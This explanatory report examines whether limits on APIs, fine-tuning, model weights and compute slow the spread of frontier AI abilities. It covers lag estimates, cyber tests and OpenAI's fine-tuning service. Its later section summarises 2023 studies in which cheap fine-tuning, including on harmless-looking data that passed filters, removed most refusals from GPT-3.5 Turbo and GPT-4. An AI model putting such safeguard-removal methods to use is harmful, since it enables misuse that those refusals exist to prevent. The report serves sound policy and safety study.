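# Restricting fine-tuning, model weights and training compute: can it slow the spread of AI capabilities?

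## Ways to obtain a frontier model's abilities

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, two examples from 2026, write software, analyse documents and work through long tasks on a computer. Few companies can build such a model. Some of its abilities could help an attacker break into computer networks or develop a biological weapon, and others have commercial or strategic value, so companies and governments have tried to limit who gets them. They can limit who queries a model, who trains it further, who downloads it and who has the computing power to build another. These limits are meant to slow what researchers call capability diffusion, the spread of an ability from its first developer to others who can use, alter or rebuild it. Limiting one way of obtaining an ability may do little if another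 stays open.

### How developers make a model

A general-purpose model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. The weights are the numbers that record those strengths. Training sets the weights by adjusting them when the network gets an example wrong. The finished weights are stored as computer files, and anyone with those files and enough suitable chips can run the model and modify it.

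The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field guided by over 100 experts, describes two stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a "base model" with broad general knowledge. Post-training refines the base model. One method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, such as a collection of X-ray images. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training process rewards the good ones. Either people or a program can judge the answers. For example, a program can check whether a sum is correct.

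Developers also use post-training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who can train the model further may be able to remove those refusals.

Most of the computing goes into the first stage, so someone who starts from another developer's finished model avoids the largest part of the cost. Someone who only wants to use the model doesn't need its weights, because an API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to the provider's servers and receive the model's output. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word.

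### Five routes

Querying the model is the easiest route and is open to nearly anyone who can pay. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received, and OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50. A 10,000-token answer therefore costs 40 or 50 cents. This route can be restricted through limited access, in which the provider or a government approves each customer. Security teams and life scientists must pass Anthropic's verification programme before they can use the advanced abilities of a second model, Mythos 5.2. Google offers the cybersecurity versions of its Gemini 4 models only to customers on an approved list, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

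Customers can sometimes change a model's behavior by fine-tuning it through the provider's service. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private version and runs it on its own servers. OpenAI charges $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1, so a job of ten million tokens costs $250. But the newest models on that price list date from April 2025, and OpenAI has closed the service to new users. Google, by contrast, made fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available in November 2026, although its frontier models already belong to the Gemini 4 generation. The models the public can fine-tune this way are generally at least a step behind those it can query. Providers impose this restriction themselves by choosing which models to offer and which customers and training data to accept.

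Anyone can download a model's weights for free if the developer has published them. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, released the weights of Inkling, a 975-billion-weight model, in July 2026. Running the model is expensive. Hugging Face's *Model Catalog* offers Inkling on eight rented Nvidia chips for $40 an hour, or nearly $29,000 for a month of continuous use. Most users would instead pay a host by the token, which can be cheaper than using a closed model of similar skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the cost of one long simulated cyberattack at roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that got about as far.

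Fine-tuning a downloadable model is cheap too, and doesn't require owning chips. Thinking Machines announced in *Tinker* that its fine-tuning service no longer had a waiting list and that anyone could sign up. By November 2026, the prices in the company's *Models & Pricing* ranged from about 40 cents per million training tokens for a small model to $32 for Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights. The ten-million-token job that costs $250 on GPT-4.1 would cost $320 on Kimi-K3.1-Pro, which is more than a year newer.

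A developer can stop others from downloading its model's weights by not releasing them. A government could stop downloads by law. *Policy Approaches*, published in 2024 by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, lists some forms such a law might take, including a ban on wide distribution, export controls, or licences for firms that receive weights.

In distillation, a developer queries a strong "teacher" model and trains its own "student" model on the outputs. Some distillation is open and ordinary. Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and other open models in the last phase of training Inkling, as Axios noted, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a paid service for distillation. Bengio and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 fine-tuning its V3 model on outputs from its stronger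 R1. That figure excludes V3's pre-training, and a developer using someone else's teacher would also have to pay for the outputs. A billion tokens from Fable 5.2 cost $40,000 at the list price. A fair guess is that a modest effort costs tens of thousands of dollars for a developer who already has a decent base model. Providers can resist distillation by capping queries and closing accounts that appear to be harvesting answers.

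The remaining route is to train a rival model from scratch. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars, so only large companies, well-funded start-ups and states can take this route. Export controls on chips target it, as would a legal cap on the computing power a developer may use in training.

(Theft would be a sixth route, and a bargain for the thief. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights.)

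### What the provider can still do

The three kinds of access that a provider can grant leave it with very different powers afterwards.

| Power | API access | Fine-tuning API | Weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Yes | Yes, and it can inspect the training data too | No, once the model runs on other people's machines |
| Refuse a request | Yes, through the model's training and through filters around it | Yes, and it can turn down a training job; the customer's training may weaken the model's own refusals | Only through the model's training, which users can often reverse |
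| Ban a user | Yes | Yes, and the user loses the tuned version | No |
| Repair safeguards | Yes, for all customers at once | Yes for the filters; the tuned model may need fresh training | It can publish a better version, which nobody has to adopt |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | Yes, tuned versions included | No; websites can delete their copies, but others remain |

The "yes" entries describe powers that a provider has but may use badly or not at all. Attackers still get past the safeguards of closed models at a high rate, according to Bengio and colleagues. Monitoring also has gaps. Anthropic stores Fable customers' data for 30 days by default to check for misuse, but in late 2026 it still let some eligible customers use Fable 5.2 with no storage, pending a new system that will run the checks on the customers' own infrastructure. Banning a user is hard when the customer is a reseller with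 thousands of users behind one account. In November 2026 Google Cloud made anonymous labels for individual end users generally available, so that it could trace a violation to one person without cutting off the whole project.

The "no" entries are more certain. AISI describes the loss of these powers as permanent, and its testers found that the safeguards on the latest open-weight models barely hindered their work.

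For customers, though, the same column is a list of advantages. AISI itself lists as a benefit of open weights that a provider cannot change or retire the model. Customers of closed models have no such assurance. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in January 2027, along with every version that customers have fine-tuned from them, and it reserves the right to act sooner if safety or legal compliance requires it. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 in 2026 until the company restored it.

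### From staged release to structured access

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to hold back a language model in 2019. In February it announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media. It released the next two in May and August and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet published a model of the full size. A group at Brown University then published a similar model (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). OpenAI's policy therefore delayed public availability by six to nine months, partly because others also held back, including a student in Munich who replicated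 the model and decided not to release it. Whether the delay prevented any harm is unclear. Solaiman and colleagues found minimal evidence of misuse, but they were monitoring public forums, where a government or a competent criminal group would be unlikely to reveal its plans.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that publishing only the small versions of GPT-2 held back good uses along with bad ones, because a smaller model is worse at everything. Shevlane thought any attempt to control a model by publishing parts of it would have the same problem: users either learn too little to run the model or enough to do what they like with it. The developer also can't take published information back or stop recipients from passing it on. Shevlane's alternative, structured access, lets people use the model as a tool while the developer keeps the files. It needs controls on modification and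 copying as well as on use, because users could otherwise remove the controls on use or rebuild the model without them. OpenAI's service for GPT-3 was an early example. OpenAI approved users and their applications, monitored traffic and could block offenders. Shevlane also proposed quotas on queries to hinder copying, and fine-tuning "at arm's length", with the developer vetting each change.

General access has since become much easier. Developers no longer need approval for ordinary applications, and vetting now centres on dangerous subjects. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic opened Fable 5.1 to everyone but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity. When a Fable customer's question triggers the biology or cybersecurity filters, a less capable model often answers it. Arm's-length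 fine-tuning has become less available, at least at OpenAI. Open release has also grown, and OpenAI, which began the experiment with cautious release, contributed to this in August 2025 by publishing its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

### Two kinds of diffusion

"Diffusion" covers two things that a restriction can affect quite differently. One is diffusion of use, in which more people use an ability under a provider's rules. The other is diffusion of possession, in which more people hold the ability free of those rules. Queries and fine-tuning services spread use. Downloads, distillation and rival training spread possession. (Someone who rents an open-weight model from a host also works under rules, but can take the same weights elsewhere if the rules become a nuisance.)

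Use of a model can spread very fast without anyone else obtaining its weights. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it priced them at less than half the price of their predecessor, Mythos Preview, and Fable has become cheaper since. Vetting customers for Mythos slows the spread of use but does not directly stop another laboratory from training an equally good model. Keeping the weights secret slows the spread of possession, but the provider can still allow use as widely as it wants. Wide use can also lead to possession through distillation, because competitors can train their own models on the outputs of a model that is sold to everyone.

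"Democratising" AI can mean letting many people use it or giving many people a say in how others use it. Shevlane argued that open release serves the first aim but weakens the second somewhat. People who download a model can do as they please with it, but they gain no influence over anyone else, and communities lose a point at which they could have set common rules. Shevlane accepted the objection that structured access puts the developer in charge, and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. How well that would work depends on those institutions, and in the examples above Anthropic and Google run the vetting themselves.

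People can use a frontier model's abilities before they can possess weights that provide them. At best, restricting weights gains the time between the two, which AISI estimated in July 2026 at four to seven months for cyber skills.

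## How far open-weight models trailed closed ones in 2025 and 2026

AISI's estimate of four to seven months is one of about ten from late 2025 and 2026. Most put the best open-weight models between four and eight months behind the best closed ones, though the full range is about three to ten months. The estimates differ partly because open models are closer behind at mathematics than at hacking, and partly because researchers measure the gap in different ways.

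### How to calculate a lag

Researchers rank models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks such as exam questions or programming problems. Once the best models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, their scores no longer differ. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

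Plotting scores against release dates gives two rising lines, one for the best closed model at each date and one for the best open-weight model. The vertical distance between the lines is the gap in points, and the horizontal distance is the lag in months.

Kimi K2.6, for example, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. GPT-5 scores just below that, and the first closed model to score clearly above it was Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025 and which scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind the closed frontier when it was released. It was also about six points behind the best closed model available that day, GPT-5.4 Pro, which scores 157.7. The lag in time grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so Epoch averages it over all the days in a period.

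The estimated lag depends on how Epoch treats ties. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the results. It counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under this lenient rule, the average lag from January to May 2026 was four months. It would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher.

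### General ability

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely over that period. It disappeared in the summer of 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched the score of the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and returned that September when OpenAI released o1-mini.

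The four-month lag that Epoch AI reported in May 2026 doesn't show that the lag had widened, because it falls inside the old confidence interval and Epoch had changed both the period and the calculation. The gap of 8 points, with an interval from 7 to 11, is more informative. Epoch compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. By that measure, four months looks too short, and the stricter estimate of six months is probably the better summary of Epoch's data.

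Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. In data running to December 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. This comparison treated models as equal only if they scored within one point of each other, a stricter rule than the 5% one. It also leaves out Llama, an American model that kept open-weight models close to the frontier in 2024. By 2026 the distinction between Chinese and open-weight models mattered little, because nearly all the leading open-weight models were Chinese.

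A longer estimate came from the US government. CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. Its method borrows from exam design. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimated model ability and task difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then put the abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 14. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. The earlier American model closest to V4 Pro in ability was GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

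DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI's results differ from these mainly because they include tasks that DeepSeek had not reported. V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, but it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench (a private test of rewriting programs in another language), 46% against 79% on a set of abstract puzzles, and 32% against 71% on hacking challenges.

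CAISI's eight-month estimate has several weaknesses. Its method gives five subject areas equal weight, and for V4 Pro two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, consisted of one benchmark each. Those two benchmarks carried two-fifths of the weight, and V4 Pro did badly on both. The hacking score was partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the challenges and inferred the rest from its fitted statistical model. The formula also gives each AI model a single ability score, which is a poor fit for a model as plainly uneven across subjects as V4 Pro. Outsiders can't check the results on PortBench, and CAISI is part of a government that regards China as a rival in AI.

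In CAISI's favour, it fixed its benchmarks before seeing the results, applied the same computing limits to every model, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a faulty set-up. A lag of eight months seems a fair estimate for unfamiliar tasks but far too long for school mathematics.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. The Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. But this assessment did not test abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had been weak, so the drop from eight months to six may be partly due to the change of tests.

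*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, measures how long open models took to match a chosen closed model, using different benchmarks for each generation. An open-weight model took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first "reasoning" model, which OpenAI released in September 2024. In the next generation, whose models work as agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each generation. That fits the Opus comparison better than the GPT-5.2 one, and three generations are a small sample for a trend.

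### Cyber skills

Researchers have studied hacking more closely than most skills because of the harm it could do. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from work for a technically trained novice to problems for someone with ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In similar tests of open models from January to September 2025, AISI had found lags of six to ten months.

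AISI also ran the models against simulated company networks, where an attacker must link many steps. One network, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first eleven steps and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when new. V4 Pro therefore trailed the frontier by more than seven months on this network, and AISI's upper figure applies only to GLM-5.2.

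AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few networks, and because a model may stall from poor long-term planning rather than poor hacking skill. The networks also had no active defenders, so they are easier to attack than a well-guarded company.

The open models look better when compared at equal cost. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Where repeated attempts help, open models may lag by less at a given budget than at a given number of tokens.

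AISI warned that its results might not predict how quickly open models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These two closed models, from April 2026, had brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill AISI had seen. GLM-5.3, which Zhipu launched in August, offered an early test. Epoch AI scored it on a separate cyber index, built from about fifteen benchmarks, mostly on constructing exploits (working attacks on a software flaw). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

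The lag is shorter when counted from a milestone. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3 could build exploits from start to finish without help. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, the first model able to do this, five months before their report. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, and has a commercial interest in the comparison. The shorter lag is consistent with the index, because a model can sometimes complete a new kind of task while remaining well behind on average. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

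A model behind the frontier can still be good enough to do damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by reverse-engineering security fixes that Mozilla had published but users had not yet received.

### Why the figures differ

Estimates of the lag vary partly because they use different benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

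| Estimate | Test material | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to October 2025 | General index | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General index | 4, or 6 with strict ties |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Own cyber tasks and networks | 4–7 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, latest generation | Agent benchmarks | 4.8–6 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Four subject areas | 6 overall, 4 on cyber |
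| Barry, GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | 60 photographs | 7 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subject areas, some tests private | 8 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 |

How far a model appears to trail can depend on the tasks chosen. In CAISI's late-2025 tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93% on a mathematics competition, slightly above GPT-5. On a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40% to GPT-5's 74% and also trailed Opus 4, a model more than five months older. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, but did worse than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks.

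Developers can also tune their models to public benchmarks by training on similar tasks. The longer lags on private tests suggest that open-weight developers do this more, and Epoch AI gives it as a reason its estimate may be too low. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American ones do, but calls it naive to attribute their results to this. Lambert considers their models strong but less robust in use, for example over long sessions.

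Lambert also says that leading American companies pay very high prices for new training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises a task, and that other developers buy them later at a steep discount. Open models can then keep up on the tasks that current benchmarks measure. Lambert expects them to struggle more with newer work in fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where the training data is more often private. Researchers have measured little of this work so far, so the published lags may understate how far open models trail on it.

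A comparison of released models also leaves out models that closed developers have trained but not yet released. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, in which case it would have waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5. Open developers also need time to test and release their models, but probably less. Open models therefore likely trail the best model in existence by some months more than they trail the best released model.

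For some users, the lag is shorter than the published figures. CAISI tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capabilities. Ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on, and only approved organisations got access to Mythos Preview. If a closed model refuses to help an attacker, the strongest model that attacker can use may well be an open one.

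Test scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. CAISI used a special prompt from Zhipu for the mathematics tests, and without it GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower. AISI made no such adjustments and says it probably underestimated the open models slightly. A criminal group with a specific target and plenty of time might get more out of an open model than either institute did.

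Even a good composite score may not match people's preferences. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from the summer of 2026, may outscore Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, which would mean a lag of weeks at most. But they preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

### Cheaper training and who gains from it

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) offers an explanation for why followers keep catching up with old models but not with new ones. Over time, chips deliver more operations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. This has what the paper calls an access effect, because more developers can afford to train a model of a given ability, and a performance effect, because each developer, including the leaders, gets a better model for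 the same money. The leaders can therefore keep reaching new abilities first while older ones spread.

The access effect extends to home computers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that run on consumer graphics cards match the performance that frontier models had reached up to a year earlier. The performance effect fades where a task has a ceiling. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on CAISI's mathematics tests, so no amount of extra computing could put a rival far ahead.

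Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined. OpenAI spent even more. These totals cover training, experiments and serving customers. Epoch considers computing power the main factor in who can compete at the frontier, and doubts that greater efficiency can make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

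### A simple delay model

A short calculation shows how long a lag such a disadvantage might produce. Suppose that a model's ability depends only on its "effective compute", meaning training compute multiplied by the efficiency with which the developer uses it. Everyone's training compute grows *g*-fold a year and everyone's efficiency improves *r*-fold, so effective compute grows by a factor of *gr* a year. The follower always has *k* times less compute than the leader. If the leader starts with effective compute *C*, then after *t* years

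leader: C × (gr)^t

follower: (C / k) × (gr)^t

The lag *L* is how far back one must go to find the leader at the follower's present level:

(C / k) × (gr)^t = C × (gr)^(t − L)

Cancelling leaves (gr)^L = k, and taking logarithms gives

L = ln k / (ln r + ln g).

With k = 10 and r = g = 3, the lag is 2.303 / 2.197 = 1.05 years, or about 12.6 months. If nobody's compute grows, so that g = 1, it is about 25 months. The follower is no further behind in ability, but both developers are improving more slowly, so the same tenfold disadvantage takes longer to make up. If only the follower's compute stops growing, the follower still matches today's leading model after 25 months, but *k* rises every year, so each later model takes longer to match.

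The lag grows only with the logarithm of the compute gap *k*, so widening the gap has diminishing returns. With r = g = 3, each doubling of *k* adds 3.8 months to the lag, whether the gap grows from 10-fold to 20-fold or from 100-fold to 200-fold.

Current values are easier to find for *k* and *g* than for *r*. Epoch estimates that training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5, a figure it labels speculative, and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, which makes *k* about 11. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Using that figure for *g* assumes that training takes a constant share of the total.

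One rough way to estimate *r* is to compare two models that score the same but took different amounts of compute to train. In data that Epoch AI published in 2025, Google's Gemma 2 27B, from June 2024, scores about the same as the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and took a tenth of the compute to train. This puts *r* at about 10 if we count from June 2023, or a little over 3 if we count from August 2022, by which time OpenAI had finished training GPT-4. One pair of models is too little evidence to choose between these estimates, so it makes sense to try both.

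| Assumptions | k | r | g | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10 | 3 | 3 | 12.6 |
| Nobody's compute grows | 10 | 3 | 1 | 25 |
| Recent estimates, slower efficiency gains | 11 | 3 | 2.5 | 14 |
| Recent estimates, faster efficiency gains | 11 | 10 | 2.5 | 9 |
| Slower gains and twice the compute gap | 22 | 3 | 2.5 | 18 |

The model predicts a lag of 9 to 14 months, which is longer than most of the measured lags. With k = 11 and g = 2.5, a six-month lag would require efficiency to improve nearly 50-fold a year, which is hard to believe of the whole field. More likely, the assumption that leader and follower are equally efficient is wrong. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year (r = 3), a six-month lag implies an effective gap of only 2.7-fold, so the follower must be getting about four times as much out of each operation as the leader. An eight-month lag implies about three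 times as much, and a four-month lag implies between five and six times as much.

Developers behind the frontier have improved their models a great deal without using much more compute. Between DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and V3.2 a year later, DeepSeek's score on Epoch's index rose by 13 points, while its training compute rose by only about a quarter. Part of the higher score came from adopting reasoning, which OpenAI had introduced with o1.

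Epoch AI doubts that followers get this advantage by inventing better methods than the leaders, who have more computing for experiments and can pay more for researchers. Followers can copy methods, but so can leaders, and even a developer who learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run. Distillation is the best candidate. Epoch's weak guess is that it narrows a tenfold gap by "several times", which is about the size of the advantage required in the delay model. Both numbers are rough, so their agreement supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

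Alternatively, the follower may have no such advantage, and the measured lags may be too short. On private benchmarks the lag is eight to ten months. Adding up to four months for the time closed developers hold their models back gives eight to 14 months, close to what the formula predicts for equally efficient developers. I expect both explanations are partly right. The balance between them matters for policy because blocking distillation could add months to the lag if followers depend on it, but would add very little if the lag simply reflects their computing power.

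## OpenAI's fine-tuning service and its closure

In 2021, OpenAI began selling fine-tuning of its closed models, which let customers change an existing model without having to train a rival. It began closing the service in May 2026. Researchers had shown in 2023 that 20 cents' worth of training could remove most of a model's refusals, but OpenAI gave a reason other than safety for the closure.

### What customers could train

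The service began with GPT-3 models. In August 2023 OpenAI added GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. OpenAI also offered two older models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, and let selected developers try fine-tuning GPT-4. GPT-4o mini followed in July 2024, GPT-4o in August 2024 and the GPT-4.1 family in 2025. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists four fine-tuning methods and the models available for each.

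| Method | What the customer supplies | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Sample requests with good answers | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano |
| Vision | The same, with images | GPT-4o |
| Preference | A better and a worse answer to each request | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano |
| Reinforcement | Requests and a grader that scores answers | o4-mini |

Reinforcement fine-tuning gives the customer the most control over what the model learns because, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains, the customer's own grader determines which answers the training rewards. OpenAI restricted this method to organisations it had verified, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API*.

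OpenAI never offered public fine-tuning for any model released after April 2025. Customers could query o3, GPT-5 and the GPT-6 models but not fine-tune them.

### Three experiments from 2023

Within two months of OpenAI adding GPT-3.5 Turbo to its fine-tuning service, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023) tested whether a customer could use the service to remove the model's refusals. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers, for less than $0.20. They then gave it 330 different requests, covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI or Meta prohibits, and had GPT-4 rate each answer for harm from 1 to 5. The share rated 5, the most harmful, rose from 1.8% before the training to 88.8% after it. Training on 100 examples instead raised it to 91.8%.

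Qi and colleagues also trained the model on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. Both weakened the model's safeguards, though neither is meant to. Training on Alpaca raised the share of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. A developer who fine-tunes a chatbot for schools could therefore weaken its refusals without intending to or noticing.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned the larger GPT-4 as part of a safety test with OpenAI. They used 340 harmful examples and estimated that the whole procedure would cost under $245, including about $63 for training. The share of 59 prohibited requests that received harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 94.9%. The test was small and a single team member labelled the answers, but neither limitation could explain such a large change. The 6.8% overstates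 how often the original model gave dangerous help, because it comes from four requests, including one for tax advice and one for an article promoting gambling.

OpenAI responded with extra filters. The next experiment, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023), found that those filters rejected Zhan and colleagues' dataset and two new sets of openly harmful examples. Pelrine and colleagues then trained GPT-4 on 100 harmless examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 0.8% to 71.2%. Training it on 1,000 examples from Alpaca instead barely changed the rate.

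The same paper is known for a result with 15 harmful examples, but the effect was narrow. The examples were hostile answers about Hillary Clinton in a training set of more than 2,000, and they made GPT-4 strongly biased against her without removing its refusals in general. The result matters mostly for companies that train on text from their users, because a few people could contaminate the data.

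| Study | Model | Training examples | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B (open-weight) | 10 harmful | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 harmful | 6.8% | 94.9% |
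| Pelrine and colleagues | GPT-4 | 100 harmless | 0.8% | 71.2% |
| Pelrine and colleagues | GPT-4 | 1,000 from Alpaca | 0.8% | 1.3% |

The percentages aren't comparable between studies. Pelrine and colleagues worded their test requests to encourage an answer, and GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 63.7% of them before any fine-tuning. Another of their tuned GPT-4 models gave harmful answers to 80.8% of these requests but only 3.5% of plain ones. The 71.2% figure therefore measures what a determined user could get, and a casual user might notice little difference.

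### Why a little training can undo refusals

Ten examples can't teach a model much chemistry or programming, but they don't need to. The model learned those subjects in pre-training, and its developer only later trained it to decline some requests about them. Zhan and colleagues found that the fine-tuning barely changed GPT-4's general knowledge, as its score on MMLU, a broad exam, went from 82.0% to 81.3%. The tuned GPT-4 also gave detailed help on a weapons question that open models handled badly. It must have already had that knowledge, because a weaker open model had written the training answers.

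OpenAI's own advice to customers fits this. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes OpenAI's Ted Sanders as recommending fine-tuning for specialised tasks and styles, and generally advising against using it to add knowledge.

Supervised fine-tuning looks for a change in the weights, Δθ, that minimises

−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

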